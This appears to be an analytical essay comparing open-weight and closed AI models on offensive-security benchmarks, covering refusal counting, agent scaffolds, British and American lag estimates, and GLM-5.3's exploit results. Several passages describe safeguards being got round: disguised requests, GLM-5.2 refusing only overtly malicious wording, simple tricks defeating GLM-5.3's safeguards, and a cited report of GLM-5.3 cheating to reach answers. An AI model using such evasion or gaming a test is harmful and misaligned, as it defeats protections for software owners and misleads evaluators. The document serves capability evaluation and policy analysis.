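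An attacker may get more out of a closed model than an ordinary customer does, because the attacker can disguise requests. In OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), Astra refused 91.5% of test requests designed to get around its safeguards, and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. CyberBench scores a refusal as a failure, with no attempt to get around it, so a refusing model's score is a lower limit on what a determined person could extract.

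A low score can also reflect a decision made during training, and approval can't give a model skills it never learned. SecurityWeek reported that Anthropic avoided training Claude Opus 5 directly on offensive tasks, and that the model was nearly as good as the restricted Mythos 5 at finding flaws but much worse at exploiting them.

Benchmark designers haven't settled on how to count refusals. *PentestEval* (2025) reran them and didn't count them as failures of skill, which made little difference because only 6 of 648 attempts to write or revise exploits ended in a refusal. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) counted them as failures but reported the refusal rate alongside the score. That seems the better convention now that refusals can account for a model's entire result. In a small test by the blogger raesene (*Pentest Tests*), OpenAI's filter blocked GPT-5.5 in all six scenarios and Claude Fable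 5 refused all six, so neither model ran any commands.

Vals AI publishes counts of refusals. It also marks cases in which a provider passed a blocked request to another model, and lets readers recalculate the score with those tasks counted as failures. Without that correction, a model's score may include work done by another model.

### How much the agent software adds

Vals AI ran every CyberBench entry in mini-swe-agent, a deliberately simple program that gives the model only a command line. Most of the evidence on what better software would add comes from companies that sell it or researchers who built it.

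*Open-Weight Models Are Catching Up*, by Pedhapati, Jaiswal and Maini, tested eight models in agent software from their company, Hacktron. Each model had to rediscover 15 recently patched flaws in Fider, an open-source web application, without internet access. More serious flaws counted for more of the score. GPT-5.5 scored 89% in Hacktron's software and 49% in Codex, OpenAI's agent software. In Hacktron's software, DeepSeek V4 scored 69% and GLM 5.2 scored 60%, both higher than GPT-5.5's score in Codex.

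Without weighting, DeepSeek found eight flaws and GPT-5.5 in Codex found seven. A difference of one flaw in one application is weak evidence for ranking an open-weight model above a closed one. GPT-5.5's improvement from seven flaws to eleven is harder to dismiss, although Hacktron has an obvious interest in the result. Claude Opus 4.8 barely improved, from 43% in Claude Code to 46% in Hacktron's software. Pedhapati and colleagues suspected that its guardrails were interfering, or that it rejected real flaws after finding them.

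Good software can also help much smaller models. SRLabs' *Beyond Fable* describes a Qwen model on a Mac laptop that produced about as many findings as GLM-5 and Claude Opus 4.6 on two applications, but only with the right software around it. The findings may not have been equally accurate or serious. The software also seems to help only models above a minimum level of skill. In APNIC's *Finding zero days with any model* (2026), a small distilled Qwen model couldn't carry out the author's procedure for finding flaws, so he used the much larger GLM 5.1 on Z.ai's machines.

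Studies of ordinary programming tasks are larger, and they disagree about the size of the effect. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites a case in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 68% of a set of tasks in one program and 34% in another. But *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) ran GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 and a third open-weight model on 642 tasks in three programs, including mini-swe-agent, and found that the choice of program mainly affected cost. Kimi K3 used 2.6 million tokens per solved task in mini-swe-agent and half as many in a program called Pi, while GLM-5.3 used about the same number in all three. Perhaps recent models depend less on their software for programming, but it is unclear whether this also holds for hacking.

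### Combining two models

Using several open-weight models can also improve results. In April 2026, Lebovic tested models on ten simulated targets, including a shop, a bank and a camera, with limits of 5 million and 25 million tokens (*DeepSeek v4 thinks different, which increases open-weight hacking capabilities*). DeepSeek V4 Pro alone did worse than GLM 5.1, but it approached the targets differently. When Lebovic took the better of the two results on each target, the pair matched Claude Opus 4.7, then a leading closed model.

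The pair had twice the token budget. Lebovic considered this fair because a full set of runs cost $3.57 with DeepSeek and $129.24 with Opus, and real users run out of money before they reach an arbitrary token limit. That is a good argument about cost, but it is less convincing as evidence that the two models complement each other, because taking the better of two results improves the score even when both come from the same model. Two runs of GLM 5.1 would have been the natural comparison. Still, a second attempt helps an attacker whatever the reason it works, because the attacker can tell which attempt succeeded.

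All the models in that test now have successors, so its results are weak evidence about the present gap. But the method is still available, and a benchmark that runs each model alone won't measure its effect.

### What fixed software can compare

Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, tested two models, Qwen 3.6 Plus and MiniMax M2.5, in three agent programs on 50 tasks. They argue that a comparison between models is valid when all of them run in the same program, because otherwise nobody can separate the model's effect on the score from the program's. CyberBench meets this condition, but its result applies only to the program it used, and another could give a different gap between models. For example, GPT-5.5 led Opus 4.8 by 6 points when each ran in its own developer's program and by 43 when both ran in Hacktron's.

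Better software wouldn't necessarily help open-weight models catch up, because closed models can use it too. DeepSeek V4 beat GPT-5.5 only when GPT-5.5 ran in Codex. When both ran in Hacktron's software, DeepSeek scored 20 points lower. An attacker with good software and an open-weight model may therefore outperform a defender who runs a stronger closed model in a general-purpose program. The attacker would probably lose that advantage if the defender used equally good software and the closed model didn't refuse the work.

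## The lag in months, as measured by the British and American governments

The British and American testing bodies, AISI and CAISI, convert scores into time because a gap in percentage points, like the eight points between OpenAI's model and DeepSeek in the Vals AI test, doesn't show how long the gap will take to close. The lag is the time between the release of a closed model and the release of an open-weight model that performs about as well. AISI treats it as preparation time, since defenders who can use the closed model have roughly that long before anyone can download a similarly capable model without the same safeguards.

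### Turning scores into months

To compute a lag, evaluators run the open-weight model and several older closed models on the same tasks, pick the closed model with the most similar score, and count the months between the two release dates. For example, GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released on 16 June 2026, did about as well on AISI's short hacking tasks as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, so its lag was four months. On AISI's simulated network, The Last Ones, its closest match was Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, so the lag was nearly seven months.

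| Open-weight model | Test | Closest older closed model | Lag |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI, short hacking tasks | Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI, The Last Ones | Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Just under 7 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, hacking only | Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, all subjects | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 6 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek's own choice of tests | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 | About 2 months |
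| DeepSeek V4 Pro | AISI, short hacking tasks | Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | AISI, The Last Ones | Below Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI, all subjects | GPT-5 (August 2025) | About 8 months |

The measured lag also depends on which closed models the evaluators tested. AISI matched DeepSeek V4 Pro with Opus 4.5 on the short tasks, but Clark, in *Import AI 465*, read AISI's chart as showing it between Opus 4.5 and the older GPT-5. If he is right, V4 Pro had caught up with GPT-5, released eight months earlier, but not quite with Opus 4.5, released five months earlier. Matching it to the nearest model gives a lag of five months. A defender has more reason to use eight, because only GPT-5's level of skill had become downloadable.

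The lag also depends on which release date is used. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 two weeks before it published the weights, so the lag is half a month longer if measured to the day people could download the model.

Evaluators can only measure a lag for levels of hacking ability that open-weight models have already reached. In April 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps that AISI had seen. When AISI published its figures in July, GLM-5.2 was still well short of both, so the lag behind those two models was about three months and still growing. AISI warned that its results don't predict whether open-weight models will repeat the April jumps.

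### The British study of July 2026

AISI tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro because each was a candidate for the most capable open-weight model when it came out. The short tasks cover finding and exploiting flaws, reverse engineering, attacks on websites, and cryptography. AISI used 70 of its 96 short tasks so that it could compare the results with those of models it had tested earlier. It judged that 18 of the 70 suit a technical person with little security experience, 25 suit someone with one to three years in security, 19 need three to ten years, and 8 need more than ten. Each model attempted every task five times, and its score was its average success rate.

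GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex at all four levels, although the comparison at the top level used only eight tasks. AISI also ran the full set of 96 tasks with 50 million tokens per task, and the same pairs of models matched. The four-month figure therefore doesn't seem to depend on the smaller set or on a tight token budget.

Each model normally had ten runs at the 32 steps of The Last Ones. GLM-5.2 reached step 7 with slightly fewer tokens than any other model and kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11, where GLM-5.2 stalled. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the best closed models at hacking even when new. AISI's other ranges gave broadly similar results.

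The lag may be longer on networks because open-weight models have more trouble keeping a long task on course than with any single technique. Clark, who co-founded Anthropic, leans towards this explanation. He suspects that open-weight models can look strong on the surface but generalise less well than closed ones. The evidence is thin, though. AISI gives its range results less weight because it has few ranges, and a single hard step can decide the outcome. GLM-5.2 was level with Opus 4.6 for the first third of the attack. If step 12 had been easier, its lag on the network might have been four months as well.

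For open-weight models released between January and September 2025, AISI had measured lags of 6 to 10 months in internal tests. The new lag of 4 to 7 months is shorter, but the two ranges overlap and the new one is based on only two models. The lag probably shrank, but it is much less clear whether it will keep shrinking, since the next open-weight release could easily move the figure by two months in either direction.

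### What the same work costs

At advertised prices, a full run on The Last Ones costs about $85 with Opus, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. These prices are for equal amounts of text, but the models didn't get equally far with it. AISI also compared costs on tasks that both models in a pair solved every time. Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task, compared with $6.12 for GLM-5.2. Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, compared with $0.28 for DeepSeek V4 Pro, about 2% as much. AISI rented its computing for the open-weight models elsewhere, so these are not the sums it paid.

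Much of DeepSeek's advantage comes from its low price for text the model has already processed, which makes up most of an agent's tokens. In the spring, according to CAISI, DeepSeek charged $1.74 per million tokens of new input and 1.45 cents per million tokens of repeated input, a discount of 120 to 1. OpenAI's discount on GPT-5.4 mini, a small model, was 10 to 1. At DeepSeek's spring price, the 100 million tokens would have cost $1.45 even if all of them had been repeats. AISI's figure was $1.19, so DeepSeek must have cut its prices before AISI calculated it.

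CAISI compared the cost of V4 Pro with that of GPT-5.4 mini, a cheap American model close to it in overall ability. V4 Pro was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, and its cost ranged from 53% less to 41% more than GPT-5.4 mini's. A buyer who needs only V4 Pro's level of skill therefore saves much less by choosing it than the comparison with Opus suggests.

AISI measured all its lags by comparing models with the same token limit. For the price of one Opus run, DeepSeek V4 Pro could have used about 70 times as many tokens, so a lag measured at equal cost would presumably be shorter, unless V4 Pro reaches a step it can't do. Neither government has published such a figure.

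### CAISI's common scale

Instead of matching models one test at a time, CAISI places them all on a single scale with item response theory, a method that psychologists developed for examinations. Each model *i* has an ability *θᵢ*, and each task *j* has a difficulty *δⱼ*. The chance that the model solves the task is

*p* = 1 / (1 + *e*^(*δⱼ* − *θᵢ*)).

A model therefore has an even chance of solving a task whose difficulty equals its ability. CAISI adjusts all the abilities and difficulties until the predicted chances fit the recorded results as closely as possible. It can then compare models that haven't all taken the same tests, as long as their tests overlap enough.

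CAISI then scales the scores so that a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving any given task. It fits one straight line to the scores over time of the American models that set a new record on release, and another to those of the Chinese ones. The horizontal distance between the two lines is the typical lag. For a single model, CAISI names an older American model with about the same score.

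DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 in CAISI's evaluation, about the same as GPT-5, which came out eight months earlier. GPT-5.5, released in the same month as V4 Pro, scored 1,260. The best American models had gained about 460 points in eight months, or nearly 60 a month. CAISI's margin of error for V4 Pro was plus or minus 28 points, or about half a month of progress at that rate.

### Two, five or eight months for DeepSeek V4 Pro

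The choice of tests made a far larger difference than that margin. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose for its own technical report, V4 Pro was about level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were only two months older. CAISI committed to its benchmarks before seeing any results, and included some with unpublished tasks, which developers can't train on. V4 Pro scored 44% on PortBench, an unpublished programming test, while Opus 4.6 scored 60%. On the abstract puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, V4 Pro scored 46% and Opus 4.6 scored 63%. The two models were close on mathematics and science questions. CAISI's estimate of eight months deserves more trust than the two months implied by DeepSeek's report, because developers have an incentive to report the tests on which their models do well.

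CAISI's lag of eight months is longer than AISI's five mostly because the two figures cover different subjects. CAISI's figure gives equal weight to hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics, while AISI's covers only hacking. For GLM-5.2, CAISI calculated a lag of six months across all subjects and four months for hacking alone (CAISI, 2026). If the same two-month difference applied to V4 Pro, CAISI's figure for hacking would be about six months, close to AISI's five.

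It is far from certain that this lag applies to hacking. In CAISI's 2025 evaluation of an earlier model, DeepSeek V3.1, the gap to the best American model was largest in software engineering and hacking, according to NIST. CAISI's evaluation of V4 Pro included one hacking test, CTF-Archive-Diamond, a set of 285 difficult puzzles in which the solver has to break into a small program or system. V4 Pro also did poorly, solving an estimated 32%, the same share as GPT-5.4 mini, while Opus 4.6 solved 46% and GPT-5.5 71%.

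Task difficulty may explain some of the remaining difference between the two estimates. CAISI picked hard puzzles, while 43 of AISI's 70 tasks belong to its two easier levels, where V4 Pro may have kept up more easily. The two bodies also set different token limits and counted tokens differently. AISI's lag for V4 Pro rises to more than seven months on The Last Ones, so the British and American results are closer than the figures of five and eight months suggest.

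As of early December 2026, neither government appears to have published a test of a newer DeepSeek model. If Vals AI tested V4.1 Flash, there is no official estimate of the lag for the model that scored 73%.

### Kimi K3 on The Last Ones and ExploitBench

The two governments tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 together in July 2026, before its weights were due to be released. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers only a few tests because of how the model was hosted at the time. They were The Last Ones and ExploitBench, a Carnegie Mellon University test with 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. In ExploitBench, the model gets partial credit for each stage towards a complete exploit, from early stages such as crashing the program to the last, running any code the attacker likes.

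| | Average step on The Last Ones, of 32 | Complete attacks | ExploitBench score | Flaws exploited to the last stage, of 41 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GLM-5.2 | 11 | None reported | 24% | 0 |
| Kimi K3 | 17 | 1 in 10 | 32% | 0 |
| Leading American models | 28.5 | Up to 7 in 10 | 76% | 20 on average |

The American ExploitBench average and GLM-5.2's score of zero come from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, which took them from the evaluators' charts.

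Kimi K3 earned more than 40% of the leading models' ExploitBench score without producing a complete exploit. Its points came from the earlier stages, which are useful to a researcher studying a flaw but don't give an attacker control of the browser. With no successes in 41 tries, its true success rate could be as high as about 7%, far below the American models' 49%.

One complete attack on The Last Ones in ten runs is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. The average of 17 steps is firmer evidence of a gap because every run contributes to it. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own if somebody directs it to and gives it initial network access.

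The evaluators didn't express these results in months, and the answer would depend on the standard. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, both from April, were the first two models to complete one of AISI's multi-step attack simulations, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. If that simulation was The Last Ones, as seems very likely, an open-weight model finished it at least once only about three months later. That is the relevant figure for an attacker who can tolerate nine failed attempts. By the time of the test, two closed models had finished the simulation in most runs. Kimi K3 had not, so the lag by that standard was still growing.

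### GLM-5.3: the level of April or of February?

CAISI published its evaluation of GLM-5.3 on 17 September 2026, according to an analysis by Anthropic researchers (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*). CAISI judged the model the most capable open-weight model for hacking so far and estimated that it was about four months behind the leading American systems, Reuters reported in *Chinese AI model completes complex cyberattacks in tests, raises concerns*. Barry's estimate of six to seven months, based on Epoch AI's index, followed in October.

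The two estimates differ by two or three months, and the April jumps fall within that gap. CAISI's estimate of four months, counted back from GLM-5.3's announcement in mid-August, leads to mid-April, when Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were new. It implies that an open-weight model had reached roughly the level that made Anthropic restrict Mythos Preview. Barry's estimate of six to seven months implies that none had, because it leads to January or February, the time of Opus 4.6, which both governments had already matched with GLM-5.2.

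The choice of tests could account for this, as it did for DeepSeek V4 Pro. GLM-5.3 improved most visibly at writing exploits. Japan's AI Safety Institute found it more than twice as capable as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). GLM-5.2 scored between 21% and 24% on ExploitBench in CAISI's two reports. If GLM-5.3 doubled that, it would score between 43% and 49%, just above GPT-5.5's 41% and below Mythos Preview's 57%. That would fit CAISI's estimate of a four-month lag. Anthropic's own exploit tests, which put GLM-5.3 close to Mythos Preview, also fit that estimate. An index that gives more weight to other skills would show a longer lag, so the two estimates could both be right about what they measure.

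### Undefended networks, standard software and missing filters

The lack of defences on The Last Ones and the attack path its designers built in raise the scores of both open-weight and closed models. Their effect on the lag is harder to predict. If the weaker models are also clumsier, defenders would stop them more often, and the lag on a defended network would be longer than seven months.

Other conditions probably made the lag look too long. AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open-weight models and thinks its setup slightly underestimates them. CAISI ran every model in the same standard agent program, which comes with its testing software. An attacker can get better results from an open-weight model by improving the program around it or training it further for hacking. Restricted models such as GPT-5.6 Cyber get that extra training from their developers, so it would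 help both open and closed models. But only the owner of a closed model can change its weights.

CAISI also took care that a poor setup didn't lower the open-weight models' scores. It downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on rented machines in a compressed form, apparently the same one Z.ai offers customers. It then checked its setup by reproducing Z.ai's published scores on two tests.

To measure the American closed models' full hacking ability, CAISI switched off the developers' external filters, which stay on for ordinary customers. It left the models' trained refusals in place. The lag it reports therefore compares what anyone can do with a downloaded model to what an approved user or the developer can do with a closed one. An open-weight model may not be behind the public version of a closed model at all, as on CyberBench.

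In a separate test, CAISI turned the filters back on and measured how far each model got with ten ExploitBench tasks before it refused or a filter stopped it. GLM-5.2 never refused, in runs of up to 300 turns. Yet it turned down most of 30 requests that stated a harmful purpose, even when CAISI added the most effective of 30 publicly known tricks for getting around refusals. Its training evidently taught it to recognise malicious wording rather than dangerous work, and an attacker can leave that wording out. UK AISI and CAISI found that Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting exploits or attacks either.

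### How the lag can shrink while the gap grows

The gap in ability at any moment is roughly the lag multiplied by the closed models' rate of improvement. If closed models gain 30 points a month on CAISI's scale and open-weight models are eight months behind, the gap is 240 points. If closed models then speed up to 60 points a month while the lag falls to five months, the gap grows to 300 points. Open-weight models would then take less time to match a given closed model, but they would be further behind the best current one.

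Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models had trailed closed ones by an average of four months and 8 points on its general index of ability. Those 8 points are about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight months apart. Both averages make sense if closed models as a group were improving about twice as fast as OpenAI's models had between those two releases.

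The gap on ExploitBench also widened within a few weeks. In early July, Mythos Preview led GLM-5.2, then the best open-weight model, by 36 points in CAISI's results. Later that month, Kimi K3 scored 8 points higher than GLM-5.2, but the leading American models were by then 44 points ahead of Kimi K3. GLM-5.2's score differed by three points between the two reports, so a small part of the change may come from how CAISI ran the test.

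Percentages add a complication of their own, because the same difference in ability produces a large gap on some tasks and a small one on others. By CAISI's formula, GPT-5.5's lead of 460 points over DeepSeek V4 Pro means about 14 times the odds of success on any task:

| DeepSeek V4 Pro's chance of success | GPT-5.5's chance | Gap in percentage points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 43% | 38 |
| 20% | 78% | 58 |
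| 50% | 93% | 43 |
| 90% | 99% | 9 |

The lag is eight months in every row. The two models would score almost the same on a test whose tasks were all easy or all too hard for either model.

The gap in scores can shrink while the lag in months grows. The leading American models already average 28.5 of the 32 steps on The Last Ones, so they can gain at most 3.5 more. Open-weight models can still gain 15, so the gap on this network will almost certainly narrow, even if closed models pull further ahead on harder ones. If closed models stopped improving, the lag of an open-weight model that stayed just below them would grow by a month each month, while the gap in scores stayed the same.

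A third way to measure ability is by the length of the tasks a model can complete, counted in the time a human expert would need. Lyptus Research did this with 291 hacking tasks, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months*. It estimated that the length had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024 and that open models were also about 5.7 months behind the best closed models, so they could handle tasks about half as long. Lyptus measured a slower pace for the whole period since 2019, one doubling every 9.8 months. At that pace, the same lag would mean open models could handle tasks about two-thirds as long.

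## GLM-5.3 as tested by Z.ai, Anthropic and Irregular

GLM-5.3's results varied sharply between tests. In Anthropic's tests, it wrote working browser exploits about as often as Mythos Preview, the model Anthropic had restricted in April. In tests by the security company Irregular, it completed only 3 of 13 simulated attacks, while the strongest closed models completed nearly all of theirs.

### More training on the same base model

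Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026, two months after GLM-5.2. Both have the same base model, which comes from the first stage of training, when a model learns to predict text. Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, attributes every improvement to post-training, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and the developer reinforces whatever worked.

Z.ai called the hacking ability "emergent" because it grew faster than the company expected, but Axios reported that Z.ai deliberately trained the model to find flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments. GLM-5.2's weights were already public, so in principle another group with enough computing power and suitable practice tasks could have made similar progress without Z.ai.

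During the safety work, only selected security partners could use GLM-5.3, in controlled environments. According to *GLM-5.3*, an analysis by the Italian technology company noze, Z.ai had planned to withhold the weights for two weeks but published them on 25 August, three days early. The licence lets nearly everyone use and alter the model freely. Only companies that sell access to it and have annual revenue above $10 billion must first pass a security review by Z.ai. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, contrasts these temporary restrictions with the lasting ones that OpenAI and Anthropic place on their strongest hacking models.

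Z.ai also released GLM-5.3-Flash, a separate, weaker model that completed 20% of the objectives in the Vals AI test. It has 321 billion parameters, fewer than half as many as GLM-5.3. By 2 September people had downloaded it about 441,000 times, compared with 94,000 for GLM-5.3.

### CyberGym no longer separates the best models

Z.ai reported a score of 84.5% on CyberGym, slightly above the 83.8% it gave for Mythos 5, Anthropic's restricted successor to Mythos Preview, according to Baptista and Chen of Reuters. CyberGym has 1,507 tasks built from real flaws, since repaired, in 188 open-source projects. In the usual version, the model gets the flawed source code and a short description of the flaw, and must write an input that triggers the flaw.

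*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), a report from Anthropic, calls this reproducing vulnerabilities. That is more accurate than press reports that described it as finding them, because the description given to the model reveals much of what a bug hunter would have to find out. The crash tasks in Vals AI's CyberBench are harder in this respect, because the model gets no description.

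Triggering a crash also doesn't necessarily reveal a flaw that matters. noze's earlier *GLM-5.3* points out that when CyberGym's creators looked for new flaws, they checked 759 crashes by hand and confirmed 9 previously unknown flaws, about one for every 84 crashes.

GLM-5.3's lead over Mythos 5 amounts to about 11 of the 1,507 tasks. Z.ai ran GLM-5.3 once on each, so a second run could easily have reversed the order. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 83.6% and DeepSeek V4 Pro 83.3%, which puts four models within about one point of each other. On tests of writing exploits, the differences are much larger:

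| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Mythos Preview | Mythos 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CyberGym | 77.2% | 84.5% | Not listed | 83.8% |
| ExploitBench, with partial credit | 24.4% | 54.4% | 57% | 78.0% |
| ExploitGym, exploits within two hours | 29 of 869 | 105 of 869 | 157 of 898 | 181 of 869 |

The Mythos Preview figures come from CAISI and from Cheng and colleagues, and the others come from Z.ai. It isn't entirely clear which model the last column describes. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* and Reuters both name Mythos 5, but the model card lists the same scores under "Fable 5 (w/ fallback)". Fable 5 is the related model that Anthropic sells to the public, and the fallback is presumably a weaker model that handles requests the safeguards block. A 78% score on ExploitBench would be surprising if a weaker model had handled much of the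 test, so the score probably belongs to Mythos 5 or to a version without the usual safeguards.

For the two-hour limit on ExploitGym, Z.ai calculated how long each model would have taken at a standard speed instead of timing it with a clock. The standard speed was 115 tokens a second for GLM-5.3 and 40 for Kimi K3. The more natural reading of the model card is that the faster model had more tokens, although noze takes it to mean that the models had equal numbers. On the first reading, two hours would allow GLM-5.3 about 828,000 tokens of output and Kimi K3 only 288,000, and Kimi K3 would need six hours to produce about as much as GLM-5.3 did in two. Kimi K3 solved 70 tasks in six hours, so at roughly equal output GLM-5.3's lead would be 105 to 70 rather than 105 to 36.

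### Anthropic's 410 attempts

Anthropic published its own tests on 29 September. Fasano and colleagues ran GLM-5.3 on ExploitBench and counted only complete exploits. GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56 of 410, according to Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*.

ExploitBench gives the model a flawed version of Chrome's V8 engine, along with the maintainers' later repair. The repair reveals the flaw, so the model's task is to use it to take control of the program. The grader checks 16 separate abilities involved in doing so. For the most advanced ones, it repeats the exploit under changed conditions, so an exploit that works under only one set of conditions fails.

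The success rates were 12.2% for GLM-5.3 and 13.7% for Mythos Preview. If all the attempts were independent, the standard error of the difference would be

√(0.122 × 0.878 / 410 + 0.137 × 0.863 / 410) ≈ 0.023,

or 2.3 percentage points. The gap of 1.5 points is well under one standard error. Two equally capable models would differ by at least this much in about half of all such tests.

The result doesn't prove that the models are equal, because the 95% confidence interval runs from a 3-point lead for GLM-5.3 to a 6-point lead for Mythos Preview. With a 6-point lead, Mythos Preview would succeed one and a half times as often as GLM-5.3.

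The attempts almost certainly weren't independent, either. ExploitBench has 41 flaws, so 410 attempts presumably means ten at each. Some flaws are much easier to exploit than others, and a model that succeeds once on a flaw is likely to succeed on it again. Statisticians correct for this with an effective sample size:

*n*ₑ = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*).

Here *n* is the number of attempts, *m* is the number per flaw, and *ρ* measures how alike the results on the same flaw are. *ρ* is 0 if those results are no more alike than results on different flaws, and 1 if all ten attempts on a flaw always succeed or fail together.

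| *ρ* | Effective attempts per model | Margin of error for the gap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 410 | ±4.6 points |
| 0.15 | 174 | ±7.0 points |
| 0.5 | 75 | ±10.8 points |
| 1 | 41 | ±14.5 points |

A plausible minimum for *ρ* is 0.15. In May, Mythos Preview produced complete exploits for 21 of the 41 flaws, with six attempts at each. If its 56 successes in September were spread evenly over 21 flaws, *ρ* would be about 0.15, and it would be higher if they were concentrated on fewer flaws.

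The table overstates the uncertainty in one way, because it treats the models as if they had worked on different flaws. Both worked on the same 41, so an unusually easy flaw raised both success rates and had less effect on the difference between them. But all six of Mythos Preview's extra successes could have come from a single flaw, in which case it might be better only at exploiting that one. Calculating an exact margin would require the results for each flaw.

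A second Anthropic benchmark, which the company hasn't published, measured how often models could take control of a program's execution. GLM-5.3 succeeded on 4 of 100 tasks and Mythos Preview on 6, another difference that chance could easily explain. Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored zero, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*, and so did GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. If all four of these models attempted the same 100 tasks, the probability that GLM-5.3 would get all four successes by chance is about 1 in 650. The results are therefore good evidence that GLM-5.3 could do something earlier open-weight models couldn't, but little evidence about whether it was better or worse than Mythos Preview.

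### Why Anthropic's result is believable

Anthropic has a commercial interest in this comparison. It sells closed models that compete with GLM-5.3 and, as Tom's Hardware noted, was preparing to sell shares to the public when it published the report. It was also asking governments to regulate advanced AI, and a dangerous model that anyone can download supports that request. Fasano and colleagues also found that simple methods usually got around GLM-5.3's weak safeguards but failed against Claude models with their safeguards on.

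Anthropic's comparison of GLM-5.3 with Mythos Preview made GLM-5.3 look closer to the best closed models than it was. Mythos Preview was five months old by the time of the report, and Z.ai's own figures put GLM-5.3 24 points behind Mythos 5 on ExploitBench. But Anthropic had a good reason to choose the older model, since it had restricted Mythos Preview because of that model's ability to write exploits.

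Z.ai's results also support the near-tie that Anthropic reported, although the two companies have nearly opposite commercial interests. Z.ai reported a partial-credit score for GLM-5.3 on ExploitBench about three points below the one CAISI measured for Mythos Preview. CAISI's estimate of a four-month lag is also consistent with a near-tie. GLM-5.3 compared less well on ExploitGym, where it solved 12% of the tasks in two hours, against 17% for Mythos Preview and 13% for GPT-5.5. The task sets and the methods of measuring time differed slightly, but these results suggest that GLM-5.3 may do less well on a wider range of software than on V8.

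In May, Cheng and colleagues expected models at Mythos Preview's level to become widely available within 6 to 12 months. It took three months, if a near-tie on ExploitBench counts as the same level.

### Three of thirteen scenarios

Irregular tests models on three kinds of work: short technical tasks, simulated attacks with many stages, and open-ended research on real software. In the simulated attacks, which make up Irregular's *CyScenarioBench*, the model has to choose a route, coordinate the steps and recover when something fails.

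In October, Irregular reported that GLM-5.3 had completed 3 of 13 scenarios at least once, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). In each of the three, it started from a foothold in one application, reached internal services, worked across several machines and extracted the target data. It repaired its own scripts when they broke, and it did not refuse any of the tasks.

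This was Irregular's best result for an open-weight model, and it followed quick improvement. GLM-5.2, released in June, completed no scenarios. Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* (2026) reports that the model often finished reconnaissance or an early exploit but then failed to complete the attack. In August, Kimi K3 became the first open-weight model to complete a whole scenario, according to *Kinesisk AI hackade nätverk i test*, an article on the Swedish business site Realtid. Two months later, GLM-5.3 completed three scenarios.

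Realtid also gives Irregular's results for two closed models, from separate evaluations that were not identical to GLM-5.3's. GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten scenarios, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon completed twelve of twelve. Chance can't explain much of the gap between these results and GLM-5.3's three of thirteen. If the scenarios had been equally hard, there would be well under a 1% chance of two equally capable models differing by as much as GPT-6 Astra and GLM-5.3 did.

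However, the totals differ, so Irregular didn't give all three models the same scenarios, and some sets may have been harder than others. If GPT-6 Astra's ten scenarios were among GLM-5.3's thirteen, GLM-5.3 completed at most three of them, so Astra's lead would still be large. If Irregular had added harder scenarios since testing Astra, the true gap would be smaller than the difference in percentages. The gap is very unlikely to disappear, because Gemini 4 Argon completed every scenario it attempted.

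Completing a scenario at least once is a generous standard. A model with a 10% chance of completing a scenario on each attempt has a 65% chance of completing it at least once in ten attempts. GLM-5.3's three completed scenarios may therefore include some that it usually fails.

Irregular saw the same kind of progress earlier in closed models, beginning with GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025. If GPT-5.2 was the first closed model to complete a scenario, Kimi K3 did the same after a lag of about seven months, measured between the two releases. AISI measured almost the same lag for GLM-5.2 on The Last Ones.

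### When the model remembers the code

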